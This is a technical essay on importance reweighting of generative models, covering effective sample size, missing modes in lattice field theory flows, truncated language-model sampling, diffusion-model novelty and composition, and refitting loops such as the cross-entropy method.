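A shift of half a standard deviation is hard to notice in any single dimension, since the old and new bell curves overlap by 80%. In one dimension exp(L) is only 1.13, but over 100 independent dimensions these factors multiply to 1.13¹⁰⁰, which is in the hundreds of thousands. If the shift is a full standard deviation in each dimension, the product is exp(50), and a computer drawing a billion samples a second would need about 160,000 years to draw that many. The base density is positive everywhere in both cases, so its support does not limit the reweighting.

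A large number of dimensions does not by itself make exp(L) large. If only one of the 100 numbers shifts, by half a standard deviation, exp(L) is 1.13 however many other numbers the model outputs. Sanz-Alonso makes this point about the "curse of dimension" often blamed when importance sampling fails. Distributions tend to be further apart in high dimensions, but they need not be. An image model that outputs thousands of pixels can be reweighted towards slightly brighter pictures with few samples, if brightness is the only thing that changes.

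Simulation can easily understate the required sample size. For a one-dimensional shift of 3.5, Sanz-Alonso estimated the chi-squared divergence from 10⁸ random draws and reported a required sample size of about 10⁴. Putting the exact value, exp(3.5²) − 1, into the same bound gives about 170,000. The estimate was probably low because outputs near 7 contribute most to ρ, and a standard bell curve produces a value that high about once in 10¹² draws.

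### Effective support

A base model can have positive density everywhere and still never produce a large part of the target in practice. The effective support is the region that the base model covers well enough to be useful. In *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories*, Nicoli, Anders and colleagues (2023) define it as the set of outputs where

q(x) > ε · p(x)

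for a chosen small number ε. Equivalently, it contains the outputs with weights below 1/ε.

An absolute threshold, such as q(x) > 10⁻²⁰, would not work. Suppose the target gives equal probability to each of 10⁵⁰ texts and the model is a perfect copy of it. Each text has probability 10⁻⁵⁰, so this threshold would exclude every one of them. With a relative threshold, the ratio of model to target probability is 1 for every text, so the effective support includes them all.

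The choice of ε depends on the number of samples. Let S be the part of the target outside the effective support. The base model's probability of S is at most ε times the target's, so the chance that n draws all miss S is at least (1 − ε·P(S))^n, or about 1 − nε·P(S) when nε is small. With 10,000 samples and ε = 10⁻⁶, the draws will almost certainly miss S, even if S contains most of the target's probability. With 10⁸ samples, the bound no longer guarantees a miss. The effective support of the same model therefore grows with the number of samples.

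### When equal weights hide a missing mode

Practitioners usually judge a weighted sample by its effective sample size (ESS):

ESS = 1 / Σ w̃_i²

where w̃_i is the weight of sample i divided by the total weight. If all n weights are equal, the ESS is n. If one sample has all the weight, it is 1. Sanz-Alonso and Wang note that the ESS is approximately n/ρ, so a low value is a warning that the sample is too small.

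A high ESS is much less informative. Suppose the target consists of two separate clusters of outputs, called modes, with half the probability on each. The base model reproduces the shape of both modes perfectly but gives the second a probability of only 10⁻⁶. The probability that 10,000 draws all miss the second mode is 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. If they do, every weight in the sample is the same, about 0.5, so the ESS is 10,000, the highest possible. But the true ρ is about 250,000, so n/ρ is only 0.04.

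In the other 1% of runs, usually one draw comes from the second mode, with a weight of 500,000. The other 9,999 draws have a combined weight of about 5,000, so this one draw makes up 99% of the total weight and the ESS falls from 10,000 to about 1. The estimate is still poor, but the problem now shows up in the ESS.

The KL criterion also fails here, because the log-weights do not concentrate around their average. Under the target, half of them are −0.7 and half are 13.1. Their average, which is the KL divergence, is 6.2. This suggests that about 500 samples would be enough, but even 10,000 samples miss half the target 99% of the time. Sanz-Alonso proposes a version of the ESS based on KL divergence, but with 10,000 samples it also equals 10,000 whenever all the weights are equal, as they are when the samples miss half the target.

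Another common check is whether the estimated variance of the weighted average is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that passing this check cannot guarantee accuracy. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every target and base model, at which the estimated variance will very probably have fallen below that tolerance. The number of samples needed for an accurate estimate, however, can be arbitrarily large. The theorem is mainly of conceptual interest, because for a tolerance of 0.1 the sample size in the bound is about 2 × 10³⁰³. But the problem also appears at ordinary sample sizes, as in the coin example, where the estimated error stayed fairly small throughout a run of a million draws and was a misleading guide to the actual error.

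They suggest instead checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated batches. This detected the problem with small samples of coin flips. They also give a case where it fails, when the target puts about half its probability on one of N equally likely outputs. The other outputs all have equal weights, so a sample that misses that one passes the test.

The average weight would reveal the missing mode because it is 0.5 instead of 1, but computing it requires the target's normalizing constant, as in the mountain example.

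### Missing modes in lattice field theory

Nicoli and colleagues studied this problem in lattice field theory, where physicists represent a field by one number at each point of a grid. The probability of a configuration φ is exp(−S(φ))/Z. The action S is easy to compute, but the normalising constant Z is not. They wanted to find the free energy, F = −T ln Z, where T is the temperature.

They used φ⁴ theory, a standard test case, on grids of 16 × 8 and 64 × 8 points. Reversing the sign of the number at every grid point leaves the action unchanged. A parameter κ controls how strongly neighbouring points align. When κ rises above about 0.275, the distribution splits into two modes, one with mostly positive values and one with mostly negative.

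The base models were normalizing flows, networks that turn simple random numbers into configurations by reversible steps, so that the exact density of each output is available. In theory their density is positive everywhere. The experiment compared two ways of training them:

- Reverse KL training minimises the average of log(q/p) over the flow's own outputs. It needs no examples from the target, but a mode that the flow never generates has no effect on the training.
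- Forward KL training minimises the average of log(p/q) over examples from the target. A flow that gives one of the examples a tiny density pays a large penalty. Nicoli and colleagues generated 50 million examples with a Markov chain method.

They then estimated Z in two ways. The q-estimator averages exp(−S)/q over samples from the flow, which gives Z. The p-estimator averages q/exp(−S) over samples from the target, which gives 1/Z. If the flow misses part of the target, the q-estimator makes Z too small and the free energy F too high. Missing one of two equal modes, for example, halves the estimate of Z and raises the estimate of F by T ln 2. If the flow puts probability where the target has almost none, the p-estimator makes F too low. The true value therefore lies between the two estimates, and a gap between them shows that the flow and the target do not match.

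At κ = 0.5 on the smaller grid, a flow trained with reverse KL found only one of the two modes, while a second flow with the sign symmetry built in found both. On the larger grid, both kinds of reverse-trained flow missed most of the target. Their q-estimates of the free energy were too high and their p-estimates were far too low, yet the error bars were often too small to see on the plot. Estimates from forward-trained flows agreed with the reference values on both grids. At κ = 0.2 and 0.3 on the larger grid, both training methods gave correct values.

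Multiplying the q-estimator's average by the p-estimator's average cancels Z and gives the average weight w̄, an estimate of how much of the target the flow covers in practice. On the smaller grid, w̄ was around 0.5 for the flow that had learned one mode. It also bounds the bias. If a quantity never exceeds M in absolute value, the missing region shifts its plain estimate by at most M(1 − w̄). (One formula in the paper has w̄ in place of 1 − w̄, but the derivation supports 1 − w̄.) For quantities with no upper limit, Nicoli and colleagues divide the configurations into shells by their action, multiply the missing probability in each shell by the largest value there, and sum the results.

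The check relies on target samples that contain both modes. If the Markov chain gets stuck in the same mode that the flow has learned, both estimators give half the true Z. They then agree, and w̄ is close to 1. Forward training depends on the same samples, and a 64 × 8 grid already needed more than 50 million of them. Someone with that many samples can measure most quantities directly, without a flow. The free energy is an exception, because measuring it without a flow takes a series of simulations at different values of κ.

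### Finding modes and weighting them

In *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to get the coverage of forward KL training without examples from the target. They train a diffusion model, which generates outputs by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. They store the model's past outputs, add noise to them, and give each noisy point an importance weight in the training objective, so that regions missing from the stored outputs count for more. They report better results than earlier neural samplers on two-dimensional targets with up to 120 modes and on systems of up to 55 particles.

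Weights cannot add outputs, so any new mode has to come from the noise. To estimate each weight, the method draws random points around a noisy output and computes the target's unnormalised density at each one. It can therefore detect a mode that the model has never produced if some of these points land near it. A wide cloud of points will hit most modes in two dimensions, but a narrow mode in a space of many dimensions is much harder to hit.

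*General-purpose post-sampling reweighting method for multimodal target measures* (Monmarché, 2026) divides the problem into three tasks: finding the modes, sampling within each one, and estimating their relative probabilities. The method does only the third. It groups existing samples into clusters, estimates the density ν_k of each cluster k, and chooses one weight per cluster so that the mixture is as close as possible to the target in reverse KL divergence. Reverse KL is safe here because the clusters are fixed in advance, so the optimisation only adjusts their weights.

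When the clusters are well separated and the target density is proportional to exp(−U), the weight of cluster k is proportional to exp(−W_k), where W_k is the average of U + log ν_k over the samples in the cluster. Since exp(−W_k) is the geometric mean of the usual importance weights exp(−U)/ν_k, a few extreme samples influence it less than they would an ordinary average. The method depends on good density estimates, since an error of 1 in a cluster's average log-density changes its odds by a factor of e, about 2.7. On simple benchmarks it corrected wrong proportions between modes, particularly when the modes were clearly separated. Monmarché states that the method will not find a mode that the original sampling missed.

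### What annealing saves

Annealing replaces one large reweighting with a series of small ones. It moves from the base model q to the target p through intermediate distributions, for example those with densities proportional to q^(1−β)·p^β as β rises from 0 to 1. Sanz-Alonso mentions this kind of tempering as an alternative to drawing more samples.

For the shift of one standard deviation in 100 dimensions, the intermediate distributions are the same bell curves with partial shifts. Each of ten equal steps shifts every mean by 0.1. Since L is proportional to the square of the shift, each step has L = 0.5 instead of 50, and ρ falls from 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 2.7. A thousand samples at each step would have an effective sample size of about 370. Ten thousand samples in total could then replace the roughly 10²¹ needed for a single step, although errors from the separate steps add up.

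This saving requires fresh samples at every step. If one only reweights and resamples the original draws, the ten rounds amount to one large reweighting, and every final output is a copy of one from the first batch. Annealing therefore has to move the samples between reweightings, usually with a Markov chain, so that they spread into the next distribution.

Annealing from the base model doesn't help with the missing mode if these moves are small. Six equal steps could raise the odds of the second mode from one in a million to even, with a tenfold increase at each step. But 10,000 initial draws probably contain nothing from that mode, and small moves cannot cross the gap. Starting from a broader distribution can help. In the φ⁴ example, the distribution has a single mode when κ is low, and samples from that mode can separate into positive and negative groups as κ rises. Nicoli and colleagues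 obtained their reference free energies from simulations at a series of κ values. They note that this takes many simulations and that the errors accumulate along the path. The errors are largest near the transition, where successive samples from the Markov chain are highly correlated.

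## What learned models generate outside their training data

The third premise of the argument is that a learned model has zero density outside the support of its training distribution. Whether this is true depends on the kind of model. A picture that differs from every training example can still lie within the support, because the examples are only a sample from the distribution. A counterexample to the premise would be a model that generates something the training distribution could never produce.

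### Language models and truncated sampling

Suppose the valley weather model has snow on its list of possible outputs, although it never snows in the valley. If the model ends in a softmax, as language models do, the network computes a number z_i, called a logit, for each output i and converts the logits into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The climate has no snow, but the model still gives snow a positive probability because the exponential of a finite logit is positive. Training lowers snow's logit, but the gradient is proportional to snow's current probability, so it shrinks as that probability does. Under plain gradient descent with one free logit per outcome, the probability falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of training, so training ten times as long reduces it to about a tenth.

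A language model applies a softmax to its whole vocabulary of tokens (words or pieces of words) at every step, and the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that if the logits are finite and no token is masked out, every finite text that the generation rules permit has a positive probability. The third premise is therefore false for such a model, whatever its training data. The probability can still be too small to matter. A text containing 20 tokens to which the model assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 each has a probability of at most 10⁻⁸⁰, and no realistic number of samples will include it. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding also gives a computed probability of exactly zero to any token whose logit is more than about 104 below the highest one.

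Common sampling rules create many more zeros, on purpose. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens at each step, sets the others to zero and rescales. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With five possible tokens, the rules work like this:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
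| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 | 0 |

Top-p sampling gives probability zero to any text that needs a discarded token at any step, and reweighting the finished samples can't recover it. This can exclude texts well inside the training distribution. Suppose a model copies its training distribution perfectly, and top-p sampling discards 5% of the probability at each step. A 100-token text from the training distribution then avoids every discarded token with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The truncated model therefore has an uncovered mass of more than 99%, all of it inside the training support. The network still computes the missing probabilities, so switching off the truncation restores them.

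### Flows and generative adversarial networks

If a normalizing flow turns random numbers z into an output x = f(z), its density is

q(x) = q_z(f⁻¹(x)) / |det J|

where q_z is the density of the random numbers and J is the matrix of partial derivatives of f at z. If q_z is a Gaussian, which is positive everywhere, and f maps onto the whole output space, then q is positive everywhere too. The training data can move probability around but cannot make the density zero anywhere. Nicoli and colleagues mention uniform distributions as another common choice for z. A flow that starts from a uniform distribution on a box can only reach the region onto which f maps that box. They also warn that a flow can be hard to invert accurately on a computer.

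A GAN's outputs lie on a thin surface, as described earlier, so the model has zero density almost everywhere, including most of the training support. The surface can also leave the training support. Suppose the training data form two clusters with a gap between them, and the GAN generates outputs in both. Its output depends continuously on its input, so if we move smoothly from an input that produces one cluster to an input that produces the other, the output has to cross the gap. Nearby inputs also give outputs in the gap, and together they have positive probability, so any GAN that covers both clusters sometimes generates outputs that belong to neither. A steep generator can make that probability small, but not zero.

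### Why diffusion models generate new images

For diffusion models, the theory seems at first to support the premise. Training adds Gaussian noise to the examples and teaches a network to remove it. From this the network estimates the score, which is the gradient of the logarithm of the noisy data's density. The sampler then follows the score as the noise level σ falls. For a noisy image y, the exact score is

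(E[x | y] − y) / σ²

E[x | y] is the average of the clean images that could have produced y, weighted by how likely each is to be the source. If the network learns the score of a finite training set exactly, this average includes only the training examples.

Suppose the training examples are the numbers −1 and 1, and the current noisy value is 0.2. At noise level σ = 1, the value is about 1.5 times as likely to have come from 1 as from −1, and the average of the two examples, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.2. At σ = 0.2, it is about 22,000 times as likely to have come from 1, and the average is almost exactly 1. As the value moves towards 1, that example becomes even more likely, and the process ends at 1. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, review why a model with the exact score can only return training examples. Reweighting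 such a model would only change how often each example appears, so it could not produce a new photograph, even an ordinary one from the same camera as the training photographs.

Trained diffusion models produce new images, and this novelty must come from the network's departure from the exact score. Kamb and Ganguli trace it to two properties of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. Locality means that the update to each pixel depends only on nearby pixels. Equivariance means that the update rule is the same at every pixel. They derived the best approximation to the exact score under these constraints. With equivariance alone, a model can only shift whole training images sideways or up and down. With locality alone, it can combine patches from different training images, but each patch stays in its original place. With both, any patch can appear anywhere,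 and the outputs are mosaics of training patches.

Their simplest case has two training images, one all black and one all white, and neighbourhoods of 3 by 3 pixels that wrap around the image's edges. In a finished output, every pixel is black or white and matches the majority colour of its own neighbourhood. Horizontal stripes meet these conditions if every stripe is at least two pixels thick. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, such stripes alone allow 4,870,846 patterns, including the two training images. If the training distribution consists of those two images, all the other patterns are outside its support.

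Given the same starting noise, the theory also predicted individual outputs of trained networks. Its median r², the share of variation it accounted for, was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the best-matching network on each of four sets of small images. However, Kamb and Ganguli calibrated the neighbourhood size to the trained networks at each stage of denoising. For a network with attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image, the median was about 0.77, compared with 0.48 for predictions from the exact score. They observed that this network often produced a more coherent object where the theory predicted a mosaic.

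Some of the new images are plainly wrong. Models trained on photographs of clothes generated trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves, and the theory reproduced these errors. The locality that allows new combinations also allows these errors. Late in denoising, the neighbourhoods are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the image can develop into a leg without information about how many legs there already are.

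With enough data, the new images a network generates depend very little on which examples it was trained on. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of networks on separate sets of face photographs, then generated images from the same noise with both. Networks trained on up to 100 photographs each reproduced training images, and those trained on 1,000 produced distorted versions of them. With 100,000 photographs each, the two networks generated nearly identical faces that did not resemble the training images.

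These faces are new relative to the training sample, but they may well lie inside the support of the training distribution, so they do not refute the third premise. Nor does the agreement between the networks show that they learned the true distribution, because they had the same architecture and could share its errors. Kadkhodaie and colleagues note that their test measures whether the result depends on the sample, and that image quality is only a rough sign that the result is correct. In tests on artificial images with a known structure, the networks came close to the best possible denoising but kept some unnecessary wave-like patterns along edges and in smooth areas. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports further evidence for such patterns in convolutional models, but transformers, another widely used architecture, do not appear to have them. Different architectures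 can therefore generalize differently between training examples.

### Data between 0 and 1

We can work out exactly what a simple model does outside the training support. Suppose the training distribution is uniform between 0 and 1, and we fit three families of distributions to it by maximum likelihood with unlimited data.

Suppose the training data are uniform between 0 and 1. A uniform distribution with adjustable ends fits them perfectly. The best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.289. The best-fitting Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails, has density 2·exp(−4|x − 0.5|). One way to reweight each model towards large values is to keep only outputs above 1.

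| Fitted family | Probability outside 0 to 1 | Draws per output above 1 | Average of outputs above 1 | Share of those above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | never happens | | |
| Gaussian | 8.3% | 24 | 1.12 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Laplace | 13.5% | 15 | 1.25 | 1.8% |

The third premise is true for the uniform model but false for the Gaussian and Laplace models. Reweighting either of those two can select outputs that the training distribution never produces. The required weights are finite, at about 24 for each output above 1 under the Gaussian and about 15 under the Laplace.

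But the data do not determine what these outputs look like. A value above 2 is about 7,500 times as common among the selected outputs of the Laplace model as among those of the Gaussian. Both models were fitted to the same data, which contain nothing above 1, so the difference comes entirely from the shape of the models' tails. More data would not remove the difference, since the fits already assume an unlimited amount.

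A more flexible family, such as a mixture of many Gaussians, could follow the edges at 0 and 1 more closely and put less probability outside them. With unlimited data and flexibility, the probability outside would shrink towards zero, much as the third premise requires. With finite data, a model with unlimited flexibility returns only its training examples, as happens with the exact diffusion score. A useful model therefore needs some restriction on what it can learn, and that restriction also affects what it generates outside the data.

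Research on out-of-distribution generalisation studies how models behave on cases that their training distribution does not produce. Whether a model is right about such cases depends on facts that may be missing from the data. For example, a model trained on numbers between 0 and 1 might output 1.2. If the numbers are proportions, this is an error. If they are lengths in metres, recorded only for objects shorter than a one-metre ruler, then 1.2 is a possible value because objects of that length exist. The training data could be identical in both cases.

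The weather model has the same problem if each output gives the temperature as well as the type of weather. We can reweight the outputs to make snow common, because its probability is positive. But the training data has no snowy days, so the model hasn't learned what temperatures go with snow and may generate snow at 15 °C. Weighting by temperature as well would remove these days, provided that we know snow requires cold and that the model generates some snowy days that are cold.

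### New counts and combinations

A Gaussian's behaviour outside its training data follows from a formula. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) measured this behaviour experimentally for deep networks in *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*. They trained GANs and variational autoencoders, the leading kinds of image model at the time, on artificial pictures. Because they wrote the program that drew the pictures, they knew exactly what the training distribution could produce.

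In one experiment, every training picture contained six coloured dots, but the trained model generated pictures with four to nine. A picture with nine dots has probability zero under the training distribution, so this is a counterexample to the third premise. The experiments used between 100,000 and a million examples, so lack of data was not the cause. When every training picture contained three objects, the models typically generated two to five.

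Models trained on discs with a variable share of red filled small gaps between the training values but not large ones. When half the discs were 30% red and half were 40% red, the most common output was 35% red, a value that never occurred in training. When the two values were 30% and 90%, the outputs stayed in two separate groups, each spread around its own value.

Models generated new combinations of features when their training set contained enough different combinations. The discs varied in size, horizontal position, vertical position and redness, which gave about 2,000 possible combinations. Models trained on 10 or 20 of these reproduced them almost exactly. With around 100, they also generated many combinations that were missing from the training set. Increasing the network from 3 million to 24 million parameters made almost no difference, and neither did halving or doubling the number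 of examples. In a similar test with three-dimensional shapes, one shape appeared in only a quarter of the colours during training. When the training set was varied enough, models generated that shape in all the other colours too. The shape remained about as common as before, so it appeared less often in its original colours.

Zhao and colleagues note that new combinations can be unwelcome, and that a model might need to memorise, for example, that swans are not black. But black swans are common in Australia. If a model trained on European photographs generated one, the image would be outside the training distribution but would still show a kind of bird that exists.

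A model can be trained to respect such a boundary. *Negative Data Augmentation* (2021) repeated the six-dot experiment but added pictures of four, five and seven dots as examples for the GAN to avoid. This kept the GAN's output to six dots, but it required knowing that other numbers of dots were wrong, which the original pictures alone did not show.

### Why multiplying densities gives zero

Diffusion models have since produced more complex combinations. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) uses CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Suppose one model, with density p₁, generates scenes with a single object at the lower left, and another, with density p₂, generates scenes with a single object at the upper right. We want scenes with both objects.

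Multiplying the two models' densities, p₁ and p₂, gives zero for every scene, so the product can't be rescaled into a distribution. A scene with two objects has zero density under both models, and a scene with one object has zero density under at least one. Dividing the product by p, the density of scenes with one object anywhere, is motivated by Bayes' rule but doesn't help. The result, p₁p₂/p, is p₁ reweighted by p₂/p, and p₁ is still zero for a scene with two objects.

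Bradley and colleagues instead combine the scores of noisy densities, which are positive everywhere, and use empty scenes as the background. If p_b is the density of the background, the combination is proportional to

p_b · (p₁/p_b) · (p₂/p_b)

For example, suppose each scene has two regions, left and right. With noise, an empty region looks occupied with probability 0.01, and a region with an object looks occupied with probability 0.99.

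| What the scene looks like | Background p_b | Left-object model p₁ | Right-object model p₂ | p₁p₂/p_b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both empty | 0.9801 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| Left occupied | 0.0099 | 0.9801 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| Right occupied | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.0099 |
| Both occupied | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.9801 |

Every model gives a scene with two objects a probability below 1%, but the combination gives it 98%. This is consistent with the proof about zero density because p₁ is small for such a scene but not zero. The combination reweights p₁ by p₂/p_b, which equals 99 for that scene. Without the noise, p₁ × p₂/p_b would be 0 × 0/0, which is undefined.

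The method works here because the two regions are independent and the background's probabilities cancel. Bradley and colleagues prove a general version. They divide the pixels into separate groups, one for each object and one for the rest of the scene, and require three things:

- In each object's model, the pixels in that object's group are independent of all the others.
- In the background, all the groups are independent of one another.
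- Outside its own group, each object's model has the same distribution as the background.

Under these conditions, a diffusion sampler that adds up the score differences gives every group of pixels the distribution it has in that group's model. The sampler does not need a list of which pixels belong to which group.

Real scenes satisfy the conditions only roughly, because objects cast shadows and can hide one another. In the experiments, models of single objects with an empty background combined well up to several objects, but the results got worse as the number approached nine. With scenes of one randomly placed object as the background, as in the Bayes version, the method failed completely and often produced no objects. That background violates the independence condition, since an object in one place rules out an object anywhere else. When the training scenes contained one to five objects,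 using such scenes as the background worked for more than five, though artefacts appeared at high numbers.

In the colour tests, yellow objects combined successfully with blue, cyan and magenta ones, but not with brown, grey, green or red ones. Yellow differs from the grey background mainly in its blue channel, so it combines with colours whose blue channel resembles the background's. More elaborate samplers also failed on the unsuccessful pairs. The combined density should in theory be correct for every pair, because it is correct whenever some smooth, reversible transformation of the pixels satisfies the conditions, but the theorem does not guarantee that a diffusion sampler can sample from it.

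### How one model goes beyond its training counts

Some designs also let a single model generate more objects than its training scenes contained. In *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, Bradley (2025) trained diffusion models on CLEVR scenes with instructions about where the objects were, given in a different form to different models. She then asked for more objects and counted them with an automatic classifier. The table gives the highest number that each model sometimes got right, as long as it also sometimes got every lower number right.

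| Form of the instructions | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1 to 3 | Trained on 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid marking every object | 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Grid marking one object at random | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List of every object's position | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Grid marking one object, locality enforced | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| List of every object's position, locality enforced | not tested | 9 | not tested |

The grid that marks every object and the list contain the same kind of information about the same pictures. However, after training on pictures with one to three objects, the grid model generated pictures with up to seven, while the list model generated no more than three. The training distribution alone therefore could not have determined the limit.

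Bradley explains this by extending locality to the instructions. In the successful model, the score at each pixel depended mainly on nearby pixels and on instructions about nearby positions. Such a model can draw a seventh object with the same local rule it uses for the first. In the models that failed, the score also depended on instructions about distant positions, and seven instructions at once were unlike anything in training. To test whether locality was the cause, she built locality into the architecture of the failing models and trained them on the same pictures. Both could then draw up to nine objects.

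It is less clear how far this explains large text-to-image models, where a phrase such as "watercolour" affects every pixel. In SDXL, a widely used example, Bradley found that the influence of the instructions was mostly not confined to local regions of pixels, but she found evidence of a similar separation in the model's internal features.

### When the combined outputs are wrong

Anyone can check the scenes above by counting the objects, but scientists want to combine models to predict results they don't already know. A biologist may have images of untreated cells, cells given drug A and cells given drug B, and want to predict the effect of both drugs together. If the drugs act on separate mechanisms, the density for both is proportional to p_A·p_B/p_0, the same formula as for two objects in a scene. Here p_A and p_B are the densities for cells given each drug alone, and p_0 is the density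 for untreated cells.

*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why samples from such a combination can be wrong. One is that a sampler that adds up noisy scores can miss the target even with perfect models, because the sum is not in general the score of the noisy combination. For example, the geometric average of two bell curves with mean zero and variances 0.1 and 10 has variance 0.2, but in the paper's analysis this sampler produces variance 1. Feynman–Kac correctors reduce this error by running many samples in parallel, weighting them and resampling as the noise falls.

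The other reason is that the learned scores are themselves wrong, particularly where the models had few training examples. Suppose a measurement on untreated cells has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each drug alone raises the mean to 3. The formula puts the mean for both drugs at 6. The combined score at x is

(3 − x) + (3 − x) − (−x) = 6 − x

which is zero at 6, as it should be. But only about one untreated cell in a billion has a value above 6, so the network has no examples from which to learn the score of untreated cells there. If its estimate levels off at −3 for values above 3, the combined score becomes 9 − 2x, and the outputs centre on 4.5. The estimate was accurate for nearly every untreated cell, but the combination uses it where there were none.

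Reweighting cannot correct this mistake if the weights come from the same models. A corrector would lead the samples more accurately to 4.5, the wrong place. Soiffer and colleagues found that Feynman–Kac correction made the outputs worse when errors in the learned scores dominated. They assume that every density is positive everywhere, so exact zeros did not cause the failure. Guided sampling has a related difficulty. Nguyen, Blondé and Kalousis (2026) note in *Stein Diffusion Guidance* that diffusion models and the gradients that steer them are less reliable where data are scarce.

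Scenes with two objects are also very rare under models of single objects, yet combining those models often works. A likely reason is that each part of the scene resembles the training data, even though the whole scene does not. The network needs an accurate score for an object next to some empty floor, and the training data contains many examples of that. The value 6 in the two-drug example has no parts that resemble the training data.

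Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that in some realistic settings no method applied at sampling time can efficiently produce the right combination. They have not proved this, but they support it with theoretical arguments and experiments on synthetic and realistic data. The conjecture covers ordinary diffusion models, whose architecture and training are not designed for new combinations. Changing the network could therefore still work, as it did when enforcing locality took Bradley's models from two or three objects to nine.

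## Reweighting the training data and fitting again

Refitting means training a new model on weighted examples, whereas the methods described so far weight the outputs of a fixed base model. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over N examples, (1/N) Σ L(x_i). Weighted training replaces each 1/N with a weight w_i and minimises Σ w_i L(x_i), where the weights add up to one. The examples can be the original data, outputs of an earlier model, or a mixture.

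Refitting a model to weighted examples produces a new distribution that can have positive density where none of those examples lie, for the same reasons that the original model could go beyond its training data. The proof about zero density therefore doesn't limit refitting, because it covers only weighted outputs of the base model.

### Keeping the top tenth

Suppose the data are uniform between 0 and 1 and we want large values. We keep the largest tenth of the data, fit a model to it, draw samples from that model, keep the largest tenth of those, and fit again. We assume that every round has unlimited samples, so chance doesn't affect the result.

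| Round | Uniform family | Gaussian mean | Gaussian standard deviation | Gaussian mean, with a floor of 0.02 on the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.950 | 0.0289 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.99 to 1 | 1.001 | 0.0119 | 1.001 |
| 3 | 0.999 to 1 | 1.021 | 0.0049 | 1.036 |
| 4 | 0.9999 to 1 | 1.030 | 0.0020 | 1.071 |
| 10 | 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ to 1 | 1.036 | 0.00001 | 1.281 |

The uniform family never leaves the original range, because the best-fitting uniform distribution ends where its data end. After one round, 4% of the Gaussian's outputs are above 1, and so outside that range. After three rounds, nearly all of them are.

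The Gaussian's mean then levels off. Keeping the top tenth of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ raises the mean by 1.755σ but shrinks the standard deviation to 0.411σ, so each step is 0.411 times as long as the one before. All the later steps together cover 1.755/(1 − 0.411), or about 2.98, standard deviations of the first Gaussian, which brings the mean to 1.036. Stricter selection lowers this limit. It is 1.006 if we keep the top hundredth each time and 1.040 if we keep the top half.

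Setting a minimum standard deviation removes the limit. With a minimum of 0.02, the mean eventually rises by 0.035 every round and passes 2 in round 31, after about 30,000 draws at 1,000 samples a round. Under the Gaussian from round 1, the chance that a single draw exceeds 2 is about 10⁻²⁸⁹, so reweighting that model's outputs could not reach 2 in practice. The drawback of the minimum is that the model's outputs stay scattered even if it has found the best value.

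The data still contain no evidence about values above 1, and if such values are errors, the loop makes them more common. The rule "larger is better" also happens to apply everywhere in this example, but in most real problems somebody has to find out how good the new outputs are.

### The cross-entropy method

Rubinstein introduced a loop of this kind, the cross-entropy method, in the late 1990s. It draws samples from a model, scores them, keeps the best, refits the model to those by maximum likelihood, and repeats. The name comes from the refitting step, which minimises the cross-entropy between the kept samples and the new model. Reinforcement learning of language models also draws fresh samples from the current model in each round.

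The method has two uses, and only one corrects for the model's drift. To estimate the probability of a rare event, one uses the final model only as a proposal and weights each sample by p(x)/q(x), so the estimate is still for the original distribution. Someone looking for the best possible output omits these weights and lets the model drift toward higher-scoring outputs.

Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, brought the correction into the search for better proteins. They start from a model p₀ of known proteins and an "oracle", a trained predictor of some property such as brightness. Let S be the event that a protein is bright enough. The distribution they want is p₀ conditioned on S, with density proportional to p₀(x) · P(S | x), where the oracle supplies P(S | x). If S is very rare, almost no samples from p₀ will have a useful weight,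 so the algorithm approaches S in stages:

1. Draw samples from the current search model q, which starts as a copy of p₀.
2. Score them with the oracle and set a threshold at a chosen percentile of the scores.
3. Weight each sample by p₀(x)/q(x), multiplied by the oracle's probability that x passes the threshold.
4. Refit q to the weighted samples and return to step 1.

The ratio p₀(x)/q(x) cancels the drift of earlier rounds. If the search model generates some protein 100 times as often as p₀ does, the ratio gives each copy a weight of 1/100. The target is therefore a reweighting of p₀, and it has zero density wherever p₀ does. If p₀ is a Gaussian fitted to the data between 0 and 1 and S is "above 1", the target is the distribution from the earlier table whose average is 1.12. Refitting here only provides an efficient way to sample from a reweighted model.

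Several rival methods also refit a model to weighted samples but have no such anchor.

| Method | Weight on a sample x |
|---|---|
| Conditioning by adaptive sampling | p₀(x)/q(x) × probability that x passes the threshold |
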